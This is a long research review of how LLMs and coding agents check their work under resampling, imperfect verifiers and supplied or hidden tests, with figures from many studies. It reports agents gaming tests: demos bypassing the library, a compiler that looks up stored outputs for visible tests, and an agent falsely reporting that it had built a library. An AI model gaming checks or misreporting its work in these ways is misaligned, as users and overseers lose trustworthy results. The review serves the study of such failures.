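The direct effect of pass@k training on carefulness is unknown. Chen and colleagues and the other pass@k teams did not measure self-checking, and no published experiment appears to have trained copies of the same model on pass@1 and pass@k and compared how they check their work.

A suitable experiment would start from a model that checks some of its attempts, so that training could make checking more or less common. Researchers would train one copy on pass@1, another on pass@8, and a third on pass@8 followed by pass@1. They would use the same tasks and the same number of attempts for all three, and repeat each run several times.

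The experiments would need separate results for easy and hard tasks, because pass@8 training should encourage checking least on tasks the model usually solves. A second set of runs could subtract a small penalty from the reward for each check, since this might eliminate checks under pass@8 training but not under ordinary training.

Besides counting checks, the researchers would grade each copy's first and final answers to measure how well it repairs its mistakes. To measure how well the copies recognise errors, all of them should judge the same attempts, half of them wrong, so that a copy that approves everything scores only 50%. The researchers could also insert mistakes into unfinished attempts, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did, and see which copies recover.

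The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that pass@8 training reduces the share of wrong first answers that the model repairs from 25% to 19%, which is one possible explanation for a two-point fall in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 740 wrong first answers from each model. If 60% of first answers are correct, that means about 1,900 attempts per model, and more if many of them are attempts at the same task.

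Experiments could start with the small transformers of Yu and colleagues, who report that a single graphics processor is enough to reproduce their work. These models already have optional checks with measurable error rates. Replacing the outcome reward with a pass@k reward, at both sampling temperatures, would test whether pass@k training makes checks more common by increasing diversity or rarer by weakening the pressure on each attempt.

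## Selection experiments: best-of-n with verifiers that make mistakes

If the verifier is perfect, an agent's own checks become less valuable as the number of attempts grows. But most real verifiers accept some wrong attempts, so each additional attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong one.

### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and a fraction e of wrong ones, and the system delivers the first attempt that the verifier accepts. An attempt is correct and passes with probability p. It is wrong and still passes with probability (1 − p)e. Delivered work is therefore correct with probability

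p / (p + (1 − p)e)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Extra attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they do not make an accepted attempt more likely to be correct. If the success rate is 40% and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong attempts, the ceiling is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.06), or 87%.

If a self-check withholds half of the wrong attempts the verifier would have accepted, the ceiling rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.03), or 93%. Errors in delivered work fall from 13% to 7%, which no number of extra attempts could achieve.

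This gain depends on which errors the self-check catches. If an agent only reruns the tests that the verifier will run later, it withholds nothing that the verifier would have accepted, so the ceiling stays at 87%. If it also repairs the errors those tests reveal and so raises its success rate to 50%, the ceiling rises slightly, to 89%. A self-check that looks for different errors raises the ceiling more. If it withholds half of the wrong attempts that the verifier would accept, the ceiling is 91%, even if it also withholds a fifth of the correct attempts. Extra attempts can replace those correct ones.

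Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts. Let s be the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt, which here is p + (1 − p)e. Then n attempts deliver a correct result with probability

(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. The next table uses this formula to compare checking with sampling at equal compute. Under the table's assumptions, the self-check uses as much compute as the attempt itself, withholds half of the missed errors and repairs nothing.

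| Compute, in unchecked attempts | All spent on unchecked attempts | Half as many attempts, each with a self-check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.6% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 62.8% |
| 8 | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| 16 | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| 32 | 87.0% | 93.0% |

Extra attempts are the better use of a small budget, but the self-check becomes better as the budget grows. With a perfect verifier, the size of the budget did not affect which was better. Iyengar also proves that false positives do little harm when attempts are few. Compared with a verifier that never accepts wrong work, the loss is at most n(1 − p)e, where n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt is correct, and e is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. For eight attempts at a task with a 40% success rate per attempt, and a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong attempts, the loss is at most 4.8 percentage points.

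The ceiling on the accuracy of accepted work is much lower on hard tasks. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong attempts, accepted work is correct 99% of the time on a task the agent solves nine times in ten, but 53% of the time on one it solves one time in ten. Withholding half of the wrong attempts that the verifier accepts raises accuracy by less than one percentage point on the easy task and by 16 points on the hard one.

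### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for short programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original unit tests of HumanEval as the verifier and HumanEval+'s much larger test suite to decide which programs were really correct. Each model made at least 200 attempts at each task.

Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong when a weaker model had written them. For many of the weaker models, using those tests to select from unlimited attempts would still give lower accuracy than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

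In one HumanEval task, the program has to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also converted each number to an integer. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the solution passed, but it failed the extended tests, which included decimals. An agent that tried a single decimal value would have found the mistake.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong programs. A system scored 1 for delivering a correct program and 0 for delivering nothing, and it lost points for delivering a wrong one. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the task at all. The best number was often below 10, but for some models, including the Code Llama family, false positives increased slowly with more attempts, and it was worth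 making more of them when the penalty was low.

False positives become more common as attempts continue, even though each attempt is independent of the last, because tasks differ in difficulty. Early attempts solve the easy tasks, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, the LLM solves each easy task (58% of the total) with probability 0.87 and each hard task with probability 0.13, and the tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. As a result, 96% of accepted programs are correct on the easy tasks, but only 37% on the hard ones.

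Suppose a wrong program loses as much value as a correct one adds. Delivering an accepted program for a hard task then loses value on average, so another attempt is worthwhile only if the task might still be easy. With these figures, a second attempt is worth making but a third is not. If a self-check withheld half of the wrong programs that pass the tests, 54% of accepted programs on hard tasks would be correct, and every further attempt would add value. So when the verifier is imperfect, self-checking can make extra attempts more valuable.

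These experiments have two weaknesses. First, people wrote the tests, and tests written by a model could have different flaws. Second, the extended tests can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when researchers inspected programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones, only about half were incorrect. Stroebl and colleagues removed some faulty tasks from their MBPP experiment, but the true ceilings may still be higher than the ones they measured.

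### Stronger models and fixed tests

Stroebl and colleagues' false-positive rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas e in the ceiling formula is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Iyengar calculated e from the same collection of programs and found that it rises with a model's ability. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between e and single-attempt accuracy was 0.97.

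Both findings can be true because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model succeeds 10% of the time and the strong one 85%. With the two acceptance rates Iyengar measured, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's.

But the tests catch nearly all of the weak model's errors and only about two thirds of the strong model's. As models improve, then, a fixed test suite catches a smaller share of their errors, which leaves more for a self-check to find if it tries something the tests omit. *Checking the Checkers* reports a steeper decline for a verifier that works without an answer key, which rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

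Developers can correct for this if the verifier gives scores. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. With a fixed passing score, 16 of them accepted a larger share of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. After Iyengar reset the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did. Developers can't make this adjustment with a test suite that returns only "pass" or "fail".

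Iyengar's data come mainly from models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the exact rates are probably out of date. If the trend has continued, tests like HumanEval's now miss an even larger share of the remaining errors.

### Better verifiers and more judges

Improving the verifier also raises the ceiling, and the kind of mistake it makes matters as much as how often it makes one. *Checking the Checkers* reports error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker that compared answers with a key rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. For a model with a 40% success rate, the ceiling is 100% with the rule-based checker and 62% with the language model verifier.

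When a verifier wrongly rejects correct work, the system usually just needs more attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a common grader for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that looks for a number after the words "The answer is" and marks many correct answers wrong because they are worded differently. Another attempt may happen to use the expected phrase.

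A wrong rejection is more serious when there is only one attempt. Iyengar analysed data from a software agent whose single fix was correct for 32.5% of bugs. Delivering the fix only when a language model gave it a score of at least 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no others to deliver. A lenient passing score worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

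A developer could also collect several judgments of each answer. Iyengar compared a single judgment with a majority vote of nine on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Each judgment came from one of eight language models, picked at random.

On MATH-500, taking a vote over nine judgments raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The accuracy of the delivered answers hardly changed. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most judges make, and a third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

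On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine judgments cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Delivered accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 attempts, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64. Better checking therefore helped more when there were more attempts, the reverse of what happens with a perfect verifier.

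Spending more compute on a single verifier also has limits. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits verification into two steps, proposing possible errors in a solution and then voting on whether each is real. As the first step examined solutions in finer detail, the verifier rejected more of the wrong ones, but the improvement then levelled off.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

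An answer key is a nearly perfect verifier when only the answer matters, but a much weaker one when the argument must also be sound, because a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied how often false positives occur as the number of attempts grows. They tested Llama models and Qwen models specialised for mathematics on competition problems. An automatic grader compared final answers with the key, and people then read the solutions step by step. A solution counted as a false positive if its answer was right but its reasoning skipped essential steps or contained a significant logical, conceptual or calculation error.

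In one example, Llama 3.1 70B responded to a problem about subsets by describing a plan in seven steps, each with a heading, without doing any calculations. It then gave the correct answer, 245.

Accuracy generally rose with more attempts under both kinds of grading, but the gap between the two persisted. More sampling did not filter out flawed solutions, even with a strong reward model choosing among them. The gap was wider on harder problems, and wider for the general-purpose Llama models than for the specialised models. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower false-positive rate than the Llama model with 70 billion.

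Under automatic grading, pass@n was far above best-of-n accuracy, which suggested that a better selector could gain a great deal. Human grading lowered pass@n more than best-of-n accuracy and removed much of that difference, because many of the extra problems counted as solved in n attempts had only a lucky or badly argued answer.

Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@256 of about 23%. A high pass@n on such problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve them.

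A model that checks its own reasoning could catch errors that an answer key cannot, but only if it recognises them. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two open models to find the flawed solutions in a set of 453, and none did well. Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, and newer models may be much better.

### Verifying part of an answer

For some tasks, no verifier can judge the whole result, but it may be possible to check parts of it. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, designed a selection method for this situation and tested it on questions about medical images. (This team is separate from the Zhang teams that studied agent harnesses and pass@k training.)

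The method starts with 16 answers to the same question and gives each an initial score based on how often that answer appears. It then lists the claims in the answers, such as the type of scan, the part of the body or the main finding, and records which answers contain each claim and which contradict it, so one check can count for some answers and against others. For example, if six answers depend on the image being a CT scan and ten on its being an MRI, checking the scan type affects all 16.

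Each check uses part of a fixed budget of 16 points. A simple structured check uses 1 point, a judgment of one claim by a vision-language model uses 4, and a judgment of a complete answer uses 8. At each stage, the method chooses the check with the largest expected improvement in the best answer's score per point.

In theory, verifying claims can take far fewer checks than verifying complete answers. Six yes-or-no claims can distinguish 64 possible answers, so six reliable checks are enough to find the right one. Testing the answers one at a time takes 60 checks to find it with at least 95% probability.

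The measured gains were small. The table compares the method with a simple majority vote over the same 16 answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | At least one of 16 answers correct | Gain over majority vote, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 2,334 | 82.1% | 0.26 (−0.47 to 0.99) |
| PathVQA | 9,903 | 61.5% | 0.43 (0.05 to 0.81) |
| PMC-VQA | 10,000 | 65.1% | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.97) |
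| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 64.7% | 0.40 (−0.15 to 0.95) |

Two of the four intervals include zero. The method also estimated the reliability of its checks from the same questions used to test it, so its results may look slightly better than they would on new questions.

The main difficulty seems to have been the quality of the checks. Zhang and colleagues rate each kind of check on a scale where 0.5 means it cannot tell good answers from bad. A check rated 0.7 moves an answer's score from 50% to 70% when it supports the answer. The vision-language model's judgments of single claims had ratings between 0.50 and 0.54, so they could hardly move the scores. Its judgments of complete answers had ratings between 0.61 and 0.72. Those ratings could be inflated, because models of the same kind helped decide which answers were correct on three of the benchmarks.

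On MedXpertQA-MM, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions. For 627 of them, at least one of the 16 answers was correct, so a perfect selector would have gained 31 points, but the method gained only 0.4. For the other 706, all 16 answers were wrong, so selection could not help.

### Checking and sampling at equal compute

*Sample More, Reflect Less* tested seven methods in all and found that repeated sampling with a majority vote did better than two kinds of self-review. It made 36 comparisons on mathematics problems, each with 150 questions and the same number of generated tokens on both sides. No method was reliably better than repeated sampling. In ten comparisons the method was reliably worse, and in all ten the model was inspecting its own output. Only two of those ten differences remain reliable under a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons at once, but the methods that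 always included self-inspection did worse than repeated sampling in all 18 of their comparisons.

In one experiment, both selection methods used the same attempts. Each model produced eight answers, and the researchers compared the one it picked as best with the most common one.

| Model size | GSM8K: model picks | GSM8K: most common | MATH-500: model picks | MATH-500: most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
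| 1.5B | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

At 7 billion parameters the difference is small enough to be chance. The larger model agreed with the vote more often, but it had not become good at overruling it. When the 7B model and the vote disagreed and one of them was right, the model was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. These percentages are rough because there were few such cases.

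The experiment also shows that reflection can seem to work, judging by accuracy alone, when the self-check does nothing. In Reflexion, the model tries again only if it judges its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged every one of its answers correct, so it never tried again. It still scored well for the number of tokens it used, which was small because it produced only a single answer.

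These results apply to small models and to answers that a program can compare. Majority voting also has a limit. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that a vote over many attempts depends on whether the model's most common answer is correct. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote of nine is right only 27% of the time, less often than a single attempt. In Iyengar's data, a vote over attempts by Llama 3 8B stalled near 43% on MATH problems, although the model had solved 98% of them at least once. More votes cannot raise that limit, but a self-check that corrects the common mistake could.

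Iyengar also tested how to divide compute between producing answers and having separate models judge them, where each judgment used as much compute as an answer. On MATH-500, judging each answer once and using the remaining compute to produce more answers scored within 0.1 points of the best possible division. On GPQA, the same policy fell 2.6 points short because extra judgments helped there. Nine judgments per answer was too many on both benchmarks, scoring 1.7 points below the best division on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA.

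A rule by Singhi and colleagues (2025) lies between these extremes. As Iyengar describes it, ten times the compute should go toward about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verifications. Iyengar's adaptation of the rule was almost optimal on MATH-500 but lost 1.2 points on GPQA. The best split between solutions and verifications depended on how often the judges made the same mistakes, which a developer can measure only by testing them on answers known to be right or wrong.

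The benefit of self-correction also varies widely between tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) had several models revise their own answers on 22 kinds of reasoning problem. The change in accuracy ranged from +16.2% on logic-grid puzzles to −3.4% on questions about sarcasm. The paper also scores each task for how verifiable it is, and this score correlates with the improvement at about 0.53. These figures don't compare self-correction with extra attempts, but they suggest that self-correction is most likely to help when the model can test an answer against explicit conditions.

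In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, a 2026 study of overused checking, GPT-5 labelled where Qwen3-8B rechecked an earlier step in its reasoning. Most of these rechecks confirmed the step, and few led to a correction. A quick recheck needs only a small gain to be worthwhile, even with a perfect verifier, but long rechecks that almost never change anything would be a poor use of compute.

Repeated self-checking also has diminishing returns. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) followed models through several rounds of checking and revising their answers. Most problems left the process early, and those that remained were harder. In the later rounds, the models accepted a larger share of wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern with unit tests.

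## Agent experiments: tests supplied, withheld or written by the agent

Coding agents can check their work in more ways than models that answer questions. They can write new tests, run the project's existing ones, try out the program, or stop without checking. To study these choices, researchers have asked agents to write more or fewer tests, given them a finished test suite, or hidden the tests used for grading.

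### Test files that agents write themselves

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied six models on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. (This Chen team is separate from the three earlier ones.) Each model ran shell commands through the same simple agent program, whose standard instructions recommend testing edge cases but let the model decide when and how. The team counted how often each model wrote at least one new test file.

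| Model | Bugs with a new test file | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 bugs, yet it solved nearly as many as the two best models. The three models that most often wrote test files solved the fewest bugs. These results do not show that test files are useless, because the models differ in many other ways, and a weaker model may need its tests more.

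Comparing each model's successes with its own failures removes some of those differences. DeepSeek wrote test files for 92.3% of the bugs it solved and 82.5% of those it did not, but for Kimi the two rates were almost equal. Across all the models, agents ran their new tests an average of 6.45 times on bugs they failed to solve and 4.82 times on bugs they solved, probably because harder bugs take more work.

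Many of the test files that agents write mainly display information. An assertion checks a condition and reports an error if it is false, whereas a print statement only shows a value, which the agent then has to judge. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for a bug it solved, they contained an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions. More than half of each model's assertions compared a result with an exact expected value, which may be wrong if the agent has misunderstood the bug.

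### Asking for more test files, or none

Chen and colleagues then reran four of the models with different instructions. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini to write at least one new test file for every bug, and Kimi and DeepSeek to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Bugs solved, of 500 | Change in points (95% interval) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 359 → 359 | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | +9.0% |
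| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | 371 → 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 317 → 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 300 → 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) | −32.9% |

The instructions changed whether the agents wrote test files. GPT-5.2 started writing them for 93.2% of the bugs, while Kimi stopped for 68.0% and DeepSeek for 74.6%. Gemini started writing them for 184 of the 190 bugs for which it had previously written none. But none of the changes in the number of bugs solved was statistically significant.

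The intervals still include real losses, of up to 6.4 points for Kimi. Each model attempted each bug only once under each instruction, and results vary a good deal between attempts. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same even though its result changed on 54 bugs, 27 in each direction. For a model that varies as much as Kimi, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point loss would require about 3,900 pairs of attempts, nearly eight times as many as the study had.

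DeepSeek may have done worse when it stopped writing test files. Among the 373 bugs where it stopped, it failed on 49 it had previously solved and solved 28 it had previously failed on. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. However, DeepSeek had written test files for all of these bugs the first time, and it had solved more of them than of the others. Some of that early success may have been luck that a second attempt would not repeat.

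The agents could still check their work by running the project's existing tests, or by typing a short check directly into a command without saving it as a file. GPT-5.2's 2.4% therefore doesn't measure how often it checked its work, and the results for Kimi and DeepSeek don't show what would happen if they stopped checking altogether. Slight differences in software versions between some of the first and second runs could also have affected the totals.

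Models do differ in more basic checks. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded whether agents that wrote TypeScript programs ran the finished program's demo. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20% and Gemini Flash in none.

The savings in tokens matter if a good verifier is available. Two Kimi attempts without new test files use about as many input tokens as one attempt under the original instructions. Kimi tried each bug once under each set of instructions, and at least one of the two attempts succeeded on 360 bugs (72.0%), compared with 63.4% for the original attempt alone. Two attempts without test files would probably do about as well, so with a perfect verifier, a second attempt looks like a much better use of tokens than writing test files. With no verifier, the user would gain nothing from the second attempt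 and might get a slightly less reliable result.

### A full test suite in the working loop

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared agents that could run a ready-made test suite with agents that could not. The agents had to rebuild Microsoft's Fluent UI table, a component that displays data on web pages, as a reusable library that other developers could build into their own applications. The original uses React, and the agents had to use Angular, another toolkit for building web pages. The original code served as the specification, so there was no doubt about how the table should behave.

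The suite contained 222 tests that operated the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column heading to see whether the rows were sorted. Agents with access could see each test's name and result but not its code. One group had no access. A second could run the suite but was told to treat it as an aid, not as the goal. A third had looser instructions to use the suite to verify its work. In each group, the researchers ran GitHub's Copilot agent three times with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5, for a total of 18 runs.

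A browser test needs a page to operate on, so agents that used the suite also had to build a demo application. The demo was supposed to get its behaviour from the library. Ma and colleagues checked whether it did so for row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column of the table below shows how many of these four functions the demo implemented by bypassing the library in each run.

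| Model and access to the suite | Tests passed, of 222 | Functions that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no access | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, suite as an aid | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no access | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5, suite as an aid | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
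| GPT-5.5, looser instructions | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the suite, agents delivered real but unfinished libraries, which lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. Eleven of the 12 runs with access to the suite used it, and all eleven passed at least 221 tests. The other, a GPT-5.5 run, scored 161. But in seven of the eleven runs that used the suite, the demo bypassed the library for at least one function. In 12 cases of bypassing, the library had its own version of the function, which the demo never called, and in eight it had none.

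The researchers confirmed this with a no-op ablation, in which they replaced a library function with one that did nothing and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the library had played no part in the result. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Disabling any of the 12 uncalled library functions had no effect on the tests, while disabling any of three functions that the demos did call made tests fail.

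A developer who installed one of these unused libraries would get code that the near-perfect score did not measure. The agents' own reports did not reveal the problem either. One GPT-5.5 agent said that it had implemented the table's components, sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed, but it had written a single 1,758-line application file and no library.

Access to the suite also changed how the agents checked their work. Every run without access included between 1 and 11 files of unit tests written by the agent, while none of the 12 runs with access included any. Claude still checked its work often when it had access, running the supplied suite between 35 and 114 times per run.

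Ma and colleagues use the term "validation self-awareness" for the habit of choosing a check that suits the product and carrying it out without being asked. For a library that puts tables on web pages, that means using it in a browser as a customer would. They found no example in the 18 runs. One Claude agent working without the test suite considered a browser test but decided that its unit tests were enough, and its library lacked 33 of the tested behaviours. Despite its name, the term describes behaviour, and the researchers leave open whether the agents recognised that they had delivered the wrong thing.

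This is a small study of one task, and the groups differed in more than access to the tests. The researchers graded the runs without access by writing demo applications that called each agent's library, so in those runs the graded behaviour could not end up in a demo written by the agent. Ma and colleagues reply that building a demo is standard practice for this kind of library, and that the instructions in every group asked for reusable parts.

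The test suite was also useful. In four of Claude's six runs with access, the agent passed every test and the demo used the library throughout, whereas its best score without access was 189. Those four libraries were better products, but they too lacked their own tests and the file needed to publish them as a package.

### Visible tests that leave something out

The Fluent UI tests covered behaviour well but could not check where the code for that behaviour was. A suite can also miss faulty behaviour if it tests each feature only in isolation. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

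Each task came with a full specification and a set of visible tests that agents could run as often as they liked. Each visible test covered one feature. In a database task, for instance, one test might combine two tables, another group rows, and another filter the groups. The hidden tests used the same features together, as the specification required, so a single query might do all three.

Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. Deliberate exploits were rare, despite the name. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a second table. Some of the gap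 may arise only because tests that combine features are harder.

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, since some small programs have features that interact in complicated ways and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

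Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Strong and weak models had similar visible scores, so a developer who switched to a cheaper model would see nearly the same test results but get a worse program.

A search that selects by visible score can make the problem worse. In one run, the search repeatedly took the highest-scoring C compiler so far and gave it to the agent to improve. The agent eventually wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and returned its stored output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search ranked it above a genuine compiler from earlier in the same run, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A weak verifier caps the accuracy of best-of-n because some wrong attempts pass by chance, but here the agent was also revising its work to pass the tests.

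Adding combined tests to the visible suite cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler and made little difference on several other tasks. More tests help an agent that can combine the features but has had no reason to, and they help less if the agent cannot make the features work together.

Human supervision narrows the gap but does not remove this weakness. Zhao and colleagues also graded a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Its development relied on a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, all of which it passed. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden tests, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for agents working alone. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two.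 The standard suite checks only that valid programs work, so it could not reveal this fault.

An agent could notice such omissions by reviewing its own work. An earlier version of the SpecBench research, on making code for graphics processors faster, tested one such review. The agents were meant to speed up a complete training job, but they could measure only the speed of a piece of code on its own. In 73.8% of cases, the code became faster on its own without speeding up the full job. The researchers showed the model the history of its changes and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the measurement. In some settings, this lowered the rate of such cases by 17 to 19 percentage points. On a second set of optimization problems, it had no consistent benefit and sometimes made matters worse.

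### A tenth of the tests

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 10% of the tests and left them to work out the remaining requirements from the specification. The 22 tasks include file-format readers, language interpreters and a logic solver, each requiring roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. Agents wrote the programs in MoonBit, a new programming language with little existing code to copy. They could add their own tests, and a program counted as solved only if it passed every hidden test.

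The grading was partly inside the agent's loop, because an agent could submit its program, learn whether it had passed the hidden tests, and try again. After a failure, the agent knew to keep looking but still had to work out which requirement it had missed.

| Model | Easy tasks solved | Medium | Hard | Share of actions spent debugging, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 19.8% |
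| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 20.3% |

Debugging here covers builds, test runs, submissions and work on failures. The model that spent the largest share of its actions on debugging solved the fewest hard tasks, so the amount of checking is a poor guide to how effective that checking is. A weaker model has more errors to investigate and may investigate the wrong ones.

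Many failed programs were nearly complete. GPT-5.2-Codex's logic solver passed 4,305 of 4,312 tests, and Claude Opus 4.5's Lua interpreter passed 132 of 137. Finding the last few errors takes attention to rare cases in the specification, which a small sample of tests may not include.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Python interpreter of nearly 17,000 lines that passed none of the 653 tests, including the public ones. If the fault was in the program and not in the grading, simply running the public tests one last time would have revealed it.

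### Long jobs without feedback

An error that an agent misses can also damage its later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests to change the same software project. Each request started a new conversation, but the code stayed as the agent had left it. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never learned the results.

The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the sequences ended with all the hidden tests passing. Much of this drop comes from compounding, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would complete 20 independent requests in a row only 36% of the time. Undetected mistakes also contributed, since a request was about twice as likely to fail if the code already contained one.

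The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Reviewing finished code was no more reliable. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether an implementation was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to make a repair. This raised the share of completed sequences from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for different models. The agents could therefore fix some mistakes they had not found by themselves, though part of the gain may come from the extra round of work. The repairs also raised the share of sequences in which a change broke a previously passing test, by 3 to 9 points.

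The same study allows a rough comparison with best-of-n. Cuadron and Gupta ran every sequence eight times without feedback, and on average at least one run succeeded for 71% of sequences. A perfect verifier at the end would therefore add 20 points, for eight times the work. The message added 8 points for about five repairs per sequence, or roughly a quarter more work if a repair takes as long as a request. For the same amount of work, a verdict seems to help much more while the agent can still act on it than at the end.

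The new conversation for each request may have made earlier mistakes harder to notice. But *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, not the Wang team that studied false positives in mathematics) kept the agent in a single session and found a similar problem. Ten agents each built 73 software features in stages, without being told whether a stage had passed. They passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole.

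Agents passed the new tests of the next stage 22.6% of the time after a failed stage and 70.2% of the time after a successful one. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents wrote tests mostly for the new stage and rarely for earlier ones.

### Deciding what to check

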